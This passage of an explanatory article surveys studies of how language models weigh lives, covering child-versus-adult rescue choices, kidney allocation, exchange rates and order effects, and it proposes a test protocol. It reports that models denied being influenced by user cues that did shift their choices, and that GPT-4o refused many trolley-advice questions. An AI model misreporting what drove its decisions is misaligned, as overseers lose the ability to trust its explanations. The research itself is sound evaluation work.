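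These averages are less impressive than they look, because tossing a coin would score 0.5, and so would always saving the younger group if it were the larger one in half of the dilemmas, as the design suggests. But the averages still set a minimum for how often the models chose the larger group over the younger one. A score of 0.78 means that the models saved at least 57% of the extra lives when the larger group was older, even if they saved every larger group of younger people. When the models chose first, that minimum is only 22%.

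Qwen 3 32B, a 2025 model, scored 1.00 across all unequal dilemmas in its reasoning mode, so it practically always saved the larger group, whatever the ages, and would almost certainly save the two adults in the base case. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.74, while a similar Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 0.99. Training on people's preferences between pairs of answers also raised the score, for instance from 0.80 to 0.88 for Tülu 3 70B. Samway and colleagues suggest that this training data may already contain a preference for saving larger groups.

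Opper's *A trolley is heading towards 50 children*, an informal poll of newer models, uses the same ratio of children to adults as the base case. The trolley will kill 50 children unless someone diverts it towards 100 pensioners. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro all voted not to divert it.

The poll can only illustrate how such models answer, because almost everything besides age favoured that vote. Diverting the trolley meant killing people rather than letting others die, and the pensioners would have died slowly while survivors watched. Several of the explanations mention these features. Each model also voted only once and, according to the page, they agreed after a discussion. Claude Opus 4.6 did address the exchange rate between lives, however, and objected to treating pensioners' lives as "worth less than half of children's lives".

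*Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) includes another dilemma similar to the base case, in which a rescuer in a burning building can save one trapped child or go further in to reach five adults. The rescuer can see the child but only believes that the adults are there. The question is whether saving the five would be "morally acceptable". Someone who would save the child could still answer yes, so the answer would not reveal whom they would save.

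### The reasons models give

Samway and colleagues mainly studied how models justify their choices. They collected 425,600 responses from 85 models and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight concern consequences, such as saving the most lives or the person with the longest life ahead. The other eight concern duties or fairness, such as treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable or choosing at random. Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with those of two human checkers.

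The table shows the approximate share of reasons that concerned consequences, assuming that nearly every reason belonged to one of the two families.

| Dilemmas | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 62% |
| About age | 68% | 79% |
| About sex | 43% | 50% |

Samway and colleagues found that models appealed to consequences more often when explaining a choice they had already made than when reasoning before it. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning before a choice as mostly about duties, but the average across models is split almost evenly between duties and consequences. Models mentioned consequences most in dilemmas about age. Samway and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually discuss age in terms of life expectancy and future contributions, but discuss sex in terms of discrimination.

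Every model also gave more reasons about consequences when the groups were unequal in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. The paper does not report how often models gave saving the most lives as their reason, but it does report that models that gave this reason more often also saved the larger group more often. The same was true of models that appealed to everyone's equal worth, as Parfit's argument from equality would suggest.

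Some of the models' explanations are poor evidence of what decided their answers. One model's explanation for saving two men over two boys included the men's supposedly "longer life expectancy". Another model's reasoning favored the group with higher social standing, but the model then saved five homeless people instead of five men. Across all the models, reasons given before a choice were much better than reasons given afterwards at predicting whether a model saved larger groups. Samway and colleagues think this suggests that the earlier reasoning more accurately reflects how the model decides, although they note that a correlation can't establish this.

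### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people choose between two adult patients who need the same kidney. The study shows how models combine age with other considerations, but not how they weigh the number of lives saved, because only one patient can live in each case. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which now have successors.

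The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They were less predictable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

Some models gave firm but opposite answers when one person was younger and the other had dependants. Asked to choose between a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time. A hospital that switched from one of these models to another could reverse its priorities without meaning to.

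People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their responses. Models departed from their own usual answers less often, with rates ranging from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model rates measure how consistent the models are, not how often they agree with people.

The comparison is also uneven because it compares many people with repeated runs of one program. Much of the human figure may come from disagreement between people rather than from individuals changing their answers, as they did in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison matches how hospitals might use a model, since one system would answer repeatedly and patients would lose the variety of judgments that different doctors bring.

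### One attribute that settles everything

A second experiment tested which attribute takes priority. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either was healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Dickerson and colleagues compared the choices of 289 people with those each model made in 30 runs.

People tended to give age priority over drinking habits, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other details. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

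Dickerson and colleagues note that this closely resembles a lexical ordering. But the experiment used only one age gap and one difference in drinking, so a large weight on age could also explain the choices. A stricter test would be to narrow the age gap, perhaps to one year, and check whether DeepSeek still chose the younger patient over a healthier one who drank less.

Which attribute mattered most also depended on how the researchers asked. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers. Without them, the most important attribute changed from drinking to age for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose Patient A whenever a young heavy drinker faced an old light drinker in the same state of health.

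Dickerson and colleagues then gave the models questions from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models matched people when one patient was better on every attribute, but on several questions that divided people, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to how long the patient had waited. If they weighed the base case the same way, they would favour a child over two people of 60, but two people of 40 over the child.

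### Coin tosses and fine-tuning

When Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a coin toss as a third option, people used it across most of the questions, but the models nearly always chose a patient. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin toss more than the other models, but still much less than people. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Taurek would toss a coin to choose between the patients, and so might someone who finds their claims equally strong.

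Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models answer more like people by fine-tuning them, or training existing models further on a small set of examples. They used four smaller models and the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested how well they predicted the last ten.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin toss, before | With coin toss, after |
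|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted decisions between two options only slightly better than guessing would. Afterwards, the best of them did about as well as a decision tree, a much simpler program that learned from the same data and predicted 78% of the decisions correctly. The fine-tuned models chose lighter drinkers and patients with more dependants about as often as people did.

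None of the four models tossed a coin before fine-tuning. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed one.

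## Do a model's answers reveal a stable priority ordering?

A model's answers usually reveal a rough ordering that holds when the question changes, such as putting a human life before a sum of money. Finer comparisons, including the base case of one child or two adults, are much less stable. If a model counts a child as 1.8 adults in one version of the question and 2.2 in another, it saves the adults in the first and the child in the second.

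### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest case that models have stable priorities. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. A program picked the pairs, favoring outcomes that seemed close in value and that it had seldom compared.

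The researchers then fitted a random utility model. Each outcome *x* has a score that varies from one answer to the next around an average μ_*x*, with variance σ²_*x*. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ²_*x* + σ²_*y*))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, so two outcomes with the same average score each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The researchers fit the averages and variances to the observed percentages, then check how well the scores predict comparisons left out of the fitting.

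The scores predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce circles in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

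To find an exchange rate, the researchers include outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as saving 1, 10 or 100 people of some kind. For each kind *X*, they fit a logarithmic curve to the scores:

U_*X*(*N*) = *a*_*X* ln(*N*) + *b*_*X*

Here *b* is the score for one person, because ln(1) is 0, and *a* determines how quickly the score rises with group size. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one person to two raises the score as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

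The exchange rate between children and adults is the number of adults that scores the same as one child. Suppose one child scores 0.8 and *N* adults score *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. The scores are equal when 0.5 ln(*N*) + 0.4 = 0.8, which gives *N* = e^0.8, or about 2.2. Two adults score 0.75, slightly less than the child. If each score has a variance of 0.5, the model saves the child 52% of the time.

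This calculation turns small differences in choices into large differences in exchange rates. If the child scored 0.7 instead of 0.8, the model would save the child 48% of the time, and the rate would fall from 2.2 to 1.8. Flattening the curve has an even larger effect. With *a* = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the original gap of 0.4 between one child and one adult would make one child equal to 55 adults. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A rate like that could come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved.

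The formula can't identify lexical priority either. A rising logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so the curve for adults eventually reaches the child's score. The formula therefore gives a finite rate even for a model that would never choose the adults, however many there were. The rate also depends on group size if the curves for children and adults rise at different speeds. Mazeika and colleagues guard against some of these problems by dropping any category that the curve fits badly.

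### When a model always picks "A"

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions would alter the scores. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores stayed similar when the questions were asked in seven different languages, contained typing errors, used different labels for the options or appeared in the middle of long software logs.

The order of the options still mattered for some pairs. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option came first. But it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model picks "A" in both orders when it is indifferent. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50/50 split, which made the fitted scores much better at predicting comparisons that the researchers had left out of the fit.

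This defence suggests a way to interpret order effects in the choice between one child and two adults. If a model picks whichever side is listed first in that case, but reliably saves the child over one adult and ten adults over the child, it probably switches from saving the child to saving the adults at around two adults. If it also picks the first side when the choice is between one child and 100 adults, its answers show only an ordering habit.

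### When a model may answer "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o again about lives in 11 countries. They first used a four-point scale with no neutral option, so the model had to lean toward one country in each pair. Some countries ranked above others, as in the original study. When the researchers added "No preference" in the middle of the scale, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

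Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not recalculate the original exchange rates. But their result shows that GPT-4o's ranking of countries appeared only when the model had to rank them. This resembles the dispute over the Moral Machine, in which most people wanted cars to ignore age when a survey offered that option.

GPT-4o may give these neutral answers because it values all the lives equally, or because its training taught it to avoid ranking nationalities when it can. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate the second explanation, noting that a model may deny a preference when asked directly. Unequal groups can help separate the two. A model that values lives equally and cares about numbers should save ten people in one country over one person in another. If a model answers "no preference" instead, it is either ignoring the numbers or avoiding the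 question. The equivalent check in the base case is to offer a neutral option when the choice is between one adult and two adults of the same age.

### The same choice in a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the outcomes the same and varied the task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in various parts of the world. The models could reason briefly before answering, and each made 122,500 choices.

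The overall ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But the list contains both nuclear war and a gain of $100, so it would keep much of its order even if the comparisons between lives changed. On average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

Outcomes about human life were the least stable category by this measure. For each model, the researchers found the two settings whose rankings differed most, and the correlation between those rankings averaged 0.71. It ranged from 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.42 for Qwen3 30B.

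Exchange rates varied across the five settings even when the broad ranking stayed the same. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. If a child's weight relative to an adult's varied by this factor, a child might count as much as 1.3 adults in one setting and 3.2 in another. In the base case, the model would then save the two adults in the first setting and the child in the second.

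Trhlik and colleagues calculate these rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They divide one outcome's score by another's, with "no change" set at zero, so the result becomes very unstable when the second score is close to zero. This probably explains some of the most extreme changes, which reached a factor of about 38 or more in the most unstable 5% of pairs. The median change is less affected, and it was still about 1.9-fold when they compared human lives with $1 million or $100 million.

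The changes were larger than ordinary noise. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons tested, against 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing how much randomness the model used. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and less when they had no task. Answers to a question asked without a task may therefore not be typical of a model's answers in other settings.

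These results do not prove that a model's own priorities change with the task. A video script is written in the user's voice, so a model writing one may be predicting what the user would say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. Either way, a hospital could not assume that exchange rates from a bare questionnaire would hold when the same model helped to allocate ambulances.

### Rankings that change with the order

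*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' moral choices are transitive. Each question briefly described two wrongs, such as a failure of loyalty and a failure to protect someone from physical harm, and asked which was morally worse. The questions were not about saving lives.

The descriptions covered seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. Each of five models answered a set of 21 questions at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets per model and 60 in all. The researchers read off the probability that the model would answer "1" or "2" instead of repeating the questions, which meant testing the models without letting them reason first.

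| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, held weakly | At least a 50% chance of following the ranking in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, held firmly | At least a 90% chance in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing one of several rankings at random | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight firm rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 produced none.

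Passing in 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but 21 choices can form about 2.1 million patterns, so random choices would fit some ranking in only about one in 416 sets. However, a habit can also produce answers that fit a ranking. If each pair put the principle higher on some fixed list first, a model that always answered "1" would appear to rank the principles in the order of that list. Reversing each pair would reverse the apparent ranking.

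When Wasson and colleagues reversed the pairs, the ranking or its circular preferences changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, the reversal also changed whether the answers fitted any ranking. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and the second least serious in the reversed order.

Grok may have been indifferent between most of these violations and used their position to break ties, as Mazeika and colleagues' explanation of order effects would suggest. But a model that is indifferent between seven principles has no priority ordering among them. The explanation supports averaging the two orders, but gives no reason to treat each resulting order as a real ranking.

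### How pooling can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking. All four treated physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

Averaging can even turn two sets of circular choices into a transitive ranking. These invented figures show how often a model chooses the first-named group under two wordings:

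| | Child over two 40-year-olds | Two 40-year-olds over three 70-year-olds | Child over three 70-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second wording | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Under the first wording, the model usually saves the child over the 40-year-olds, the 40-year-olds over the 70-year-olds, and the 70-year-olds over the child. Under the second, every preference reverses, so the choices again form a circle. Averaging the two wordings hides this inconsistency, because the model then seems to rank the child first, the 40-year-olds second and the 70-year-olds third. Majority voting can cause the opposite problem, making a group's preferences inconsistent even when each member's are consistent.

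A pooled ranking can be accurate even if individual rankings don't match it exactly, because averaging removes noise and swapping two adjacent principles out of seven is enough to prevent an exact match. Physical harm was among the two worst violations in 28 of the 36 individual rankings, so its high average position has some basis. But people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level, so the models may have been responding to the severity of the examples instead of ranking the principles.

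### Suggestions, wordings and missing options

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether suggestions from the user change whom a model saves. Models from five families chose between groups of one to ten people, such as young people and old people. Some questions also included a cue favouring one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name, and others included the same cue for the other group.

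A cue caused an average change of 15 percentage points in how often a model chose a group. Repeating the questions without a cue changed that rate by only 1.1 points. A model that saves the child 55% of the time could therefore fall to 40% after one remark from a user.

Some cues had the opposite effect from the one intended. DeepSeek usually saved six old people over five young people, but when given a cue favouring the old, it saved the young in six of eight runs. Eight runs is a small sample, but about 18% of the statistically significant effects in these life-saving choices went against the cue. When the researchers later asked models about such cases, in this experiment and another on social bias, the models usually recognised the cue but denied that it had affected them. Asking a model what influenced its choice is therefore a poor substitute for varying the question.

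In the life-saving choices, letting the models reason reduced the effect of users' wishes, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%. But it more than tripled the effect of three examples in which someone had saved the smaller group. The models often treated these examples as clues to a hidden rule that they should follow.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem in several ways. It said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, but only 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?", where 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich thinks the request for advice triggered safety refusals, which an earlier study had mistaken for moral reluctance. But describing the case in full, instead of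 just naming the trolley problem, also raised the share of yes answers to 100%, so the request for advice can't be the whole explanation.

Asking a model what to do is also different from asking it what is permissible. Taurek would say that the rescuer may save either the two adults or the child. A model that answered "yes" when asked whether each option is permissible would be consistent, but its answers would not reveal a priority. GPT-4o mini kept answering "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

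The model's answers also changed over time. GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time, down from 30% when Himmelreich had put the same question to the same version nine days earlier. He suspects the cause was a change in the company's safety filters, which operate outside the model. A researcher who asked on only one of those days could not have noticed the difference.

*Incoherent by Design?* gives weaker evidence of instability. It put three versions of each question to three small models, translated the replies into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. In a dilemma about lying to a mother with dementia, 78% of pairs of replies conflicted when the questions stressed duties. Across all four dilemmas, however, the average was 25% for questions about duties and 22% for questions about consequences. Some versions gave reasons for opposite actions. One described the lie as a breach of duty,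 while another said the truth would hurt a vulnerable person, so the models may have changed their answers because the arguments changed. In the dilemma about terminally ill children and a clinic for adults, GPT-OSS-20B never contradicted itself on either kind of question.

A model may also choose between two options only because it can't propose a third. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and a new approach. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Fifteen models chose one 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but models may partly be responding to how an option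 is written.

People and models rarely chose either addition in the dilemmas where someone asked for advice about safety and security. The base case also rules out any plan that saves all three people, but it allows a different way of choosing, such as a coin toss, so a test should offer one.

### No priorities, several, or a poor test?

Unstable answers could mean that a model has no priorities, that its priorities depend on the setting, or that the questions measure them badly.

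Many models reliably save the larger group when nothing else differs, and the broad rankings that Trhlik and colleagues found held across every change of task, so it is hard to defend the claim that models have no priorities at all. But a model could still have no settled priority between one child and two adults, just as someone who always prefers a fortune to a penny may have no firm preference between two similar paintings.

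Trhlik and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the consistent direction of some changes supports it. Only 13 of 60 sets passed the test for a mixture of rankings, but this isn't strong evidence against that explanation, because the test checks whether a model draws from several rankings within one setting. A model could follow one ranking in a hospital and another in a school essay without drawing at random in either.

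The trolley results fit the third explanation better, because refusals hid an answer that appeared under other wordings. But researchers can't defend every claim about priorities by blaming the test. If a ranking appears under only one wording, they need a reason to think that this wording measures it correctly and the others don't.

Comparing a model's answers to different kinds of question is a stricter test of consistency than rewording one question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described customer would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. If a model's estimates are $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the second must be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. The models' answers often failed such checks by a wide margin, so no single set of values could explain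 them. The study tested estimates of someone else's purchasing preferences, but researchers could run the same check on lives by asking a model how many adults equal one child and comparing the number with its forced choices.

A model's stated choices also may not predict what it would do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%, while the rate at which it named its highest-scoring option fell from 37% to 30%. This suggests the open answers partly followed the new preferences, but the old and new preferences already overlapped a great deal.

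Other evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated preferences predict its other responses. Trhlik and colleagues cite work that links models' fitted preferences to the advice they give and the requests they refuse. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that the values models report do not predict their later judgments. Naming a painting or giving advice also differs from acting, and a model that operates equipment would receive instructions, tools and new information that a questionnaire does not include.

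### A protocol for the base case

A test of the base case should begin by stating all its conditions, including that everyone will die if the rescuer does nothing. The child is 8 and the adults are 40, unless a question gives another age. The test would use 14 pairs:

- one child against 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 100 adults
- one child against two adults aged 30, 50 and 70
- one adult against two, and two children against one adult, to check that numbers matter at all
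- three children against four adults, which separates Omar, who counts a child as 1.5 adults, from Ruth, who always puts number first
- two 40-year-olds against three 70-year-olds, and one child against three 70-year-olds, to check for circles

Each pair should be presented in both orders and with four wordings: whom the model would save, whom it would leave behind, which outcome it would prefer and what it would advise a rescuer to do. Half of the questions should be forced choices, and the other half should add the option of a coin toss to decide which side the rescuer saves, so that a neutral answer also determines what happens. The model should answer with reasoning in half of the runs and without it in the rest.

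This makes 32 versions of each pair. With 20 runs of each version, the test needs 8,960 answers. Repeating it at least a week later doubles the total to 17,920, far fewer than the 122,500 choices per model that Trhlik and colleagues collected. Researchers should record refusals as a separate result, along with the date, the model version and any code that identifies the company's current system. To learn how a model would behave in a particular job, they should add that job as another setting.

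The researchers should publish the result for every version before averaging the results. They could call a result firm when the model chooses the same side in at least 18 of 20 runs. A model that chose at random would save the child at least 18 times in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20 runs. A model that saved the child 95% of the time would still fall below 18 in about one of the 16 forced-choice versions. A single version below 18 therefore means little, but several with the same wording or order would suggest that the wording or order affects the model's choice.

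| Pattern | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Firm choices everywhere except near one number of adults | A stable switching point near that number |
| The first option wins near one number only | A near tie at that number |
| The first option wins at every number | A habit, with no evidence of an ordering |
| Firm choices that differ between wordings or settings | Several priorities that depend on the context |
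| A coin toss against two adults, but firm choices against one and ten | A near tie in the base case |
| A coin toss at every number, even for one adult against two | Equal chances for everyone, or a refusal to rank |

To count as a priority ordering, the answers should meet four conditions. If the model saves some number of adults over the child, it should also save any larger number. Its choices among the child, the 40-year-olds and the 70-year-olds should not form a cycle. Both results should hold across option orders, wordings and dates, with and without reasoning. Finally, the ordering should predict the model's choices in new pairs, such as ten children against eleven adults.

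Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which would stop anyone from choosing the most striking wording afterwards. The plan could also include a test of behaviour in which the model controls a simulated rescue boat, with one child on one rock and two adults on another. Before the test, the researchers would record which rock the model's written answers imply it will choose. If it sends the boat to the child after choosing the adults in every written version, researchers can't rely on the written answers to predict its actions.
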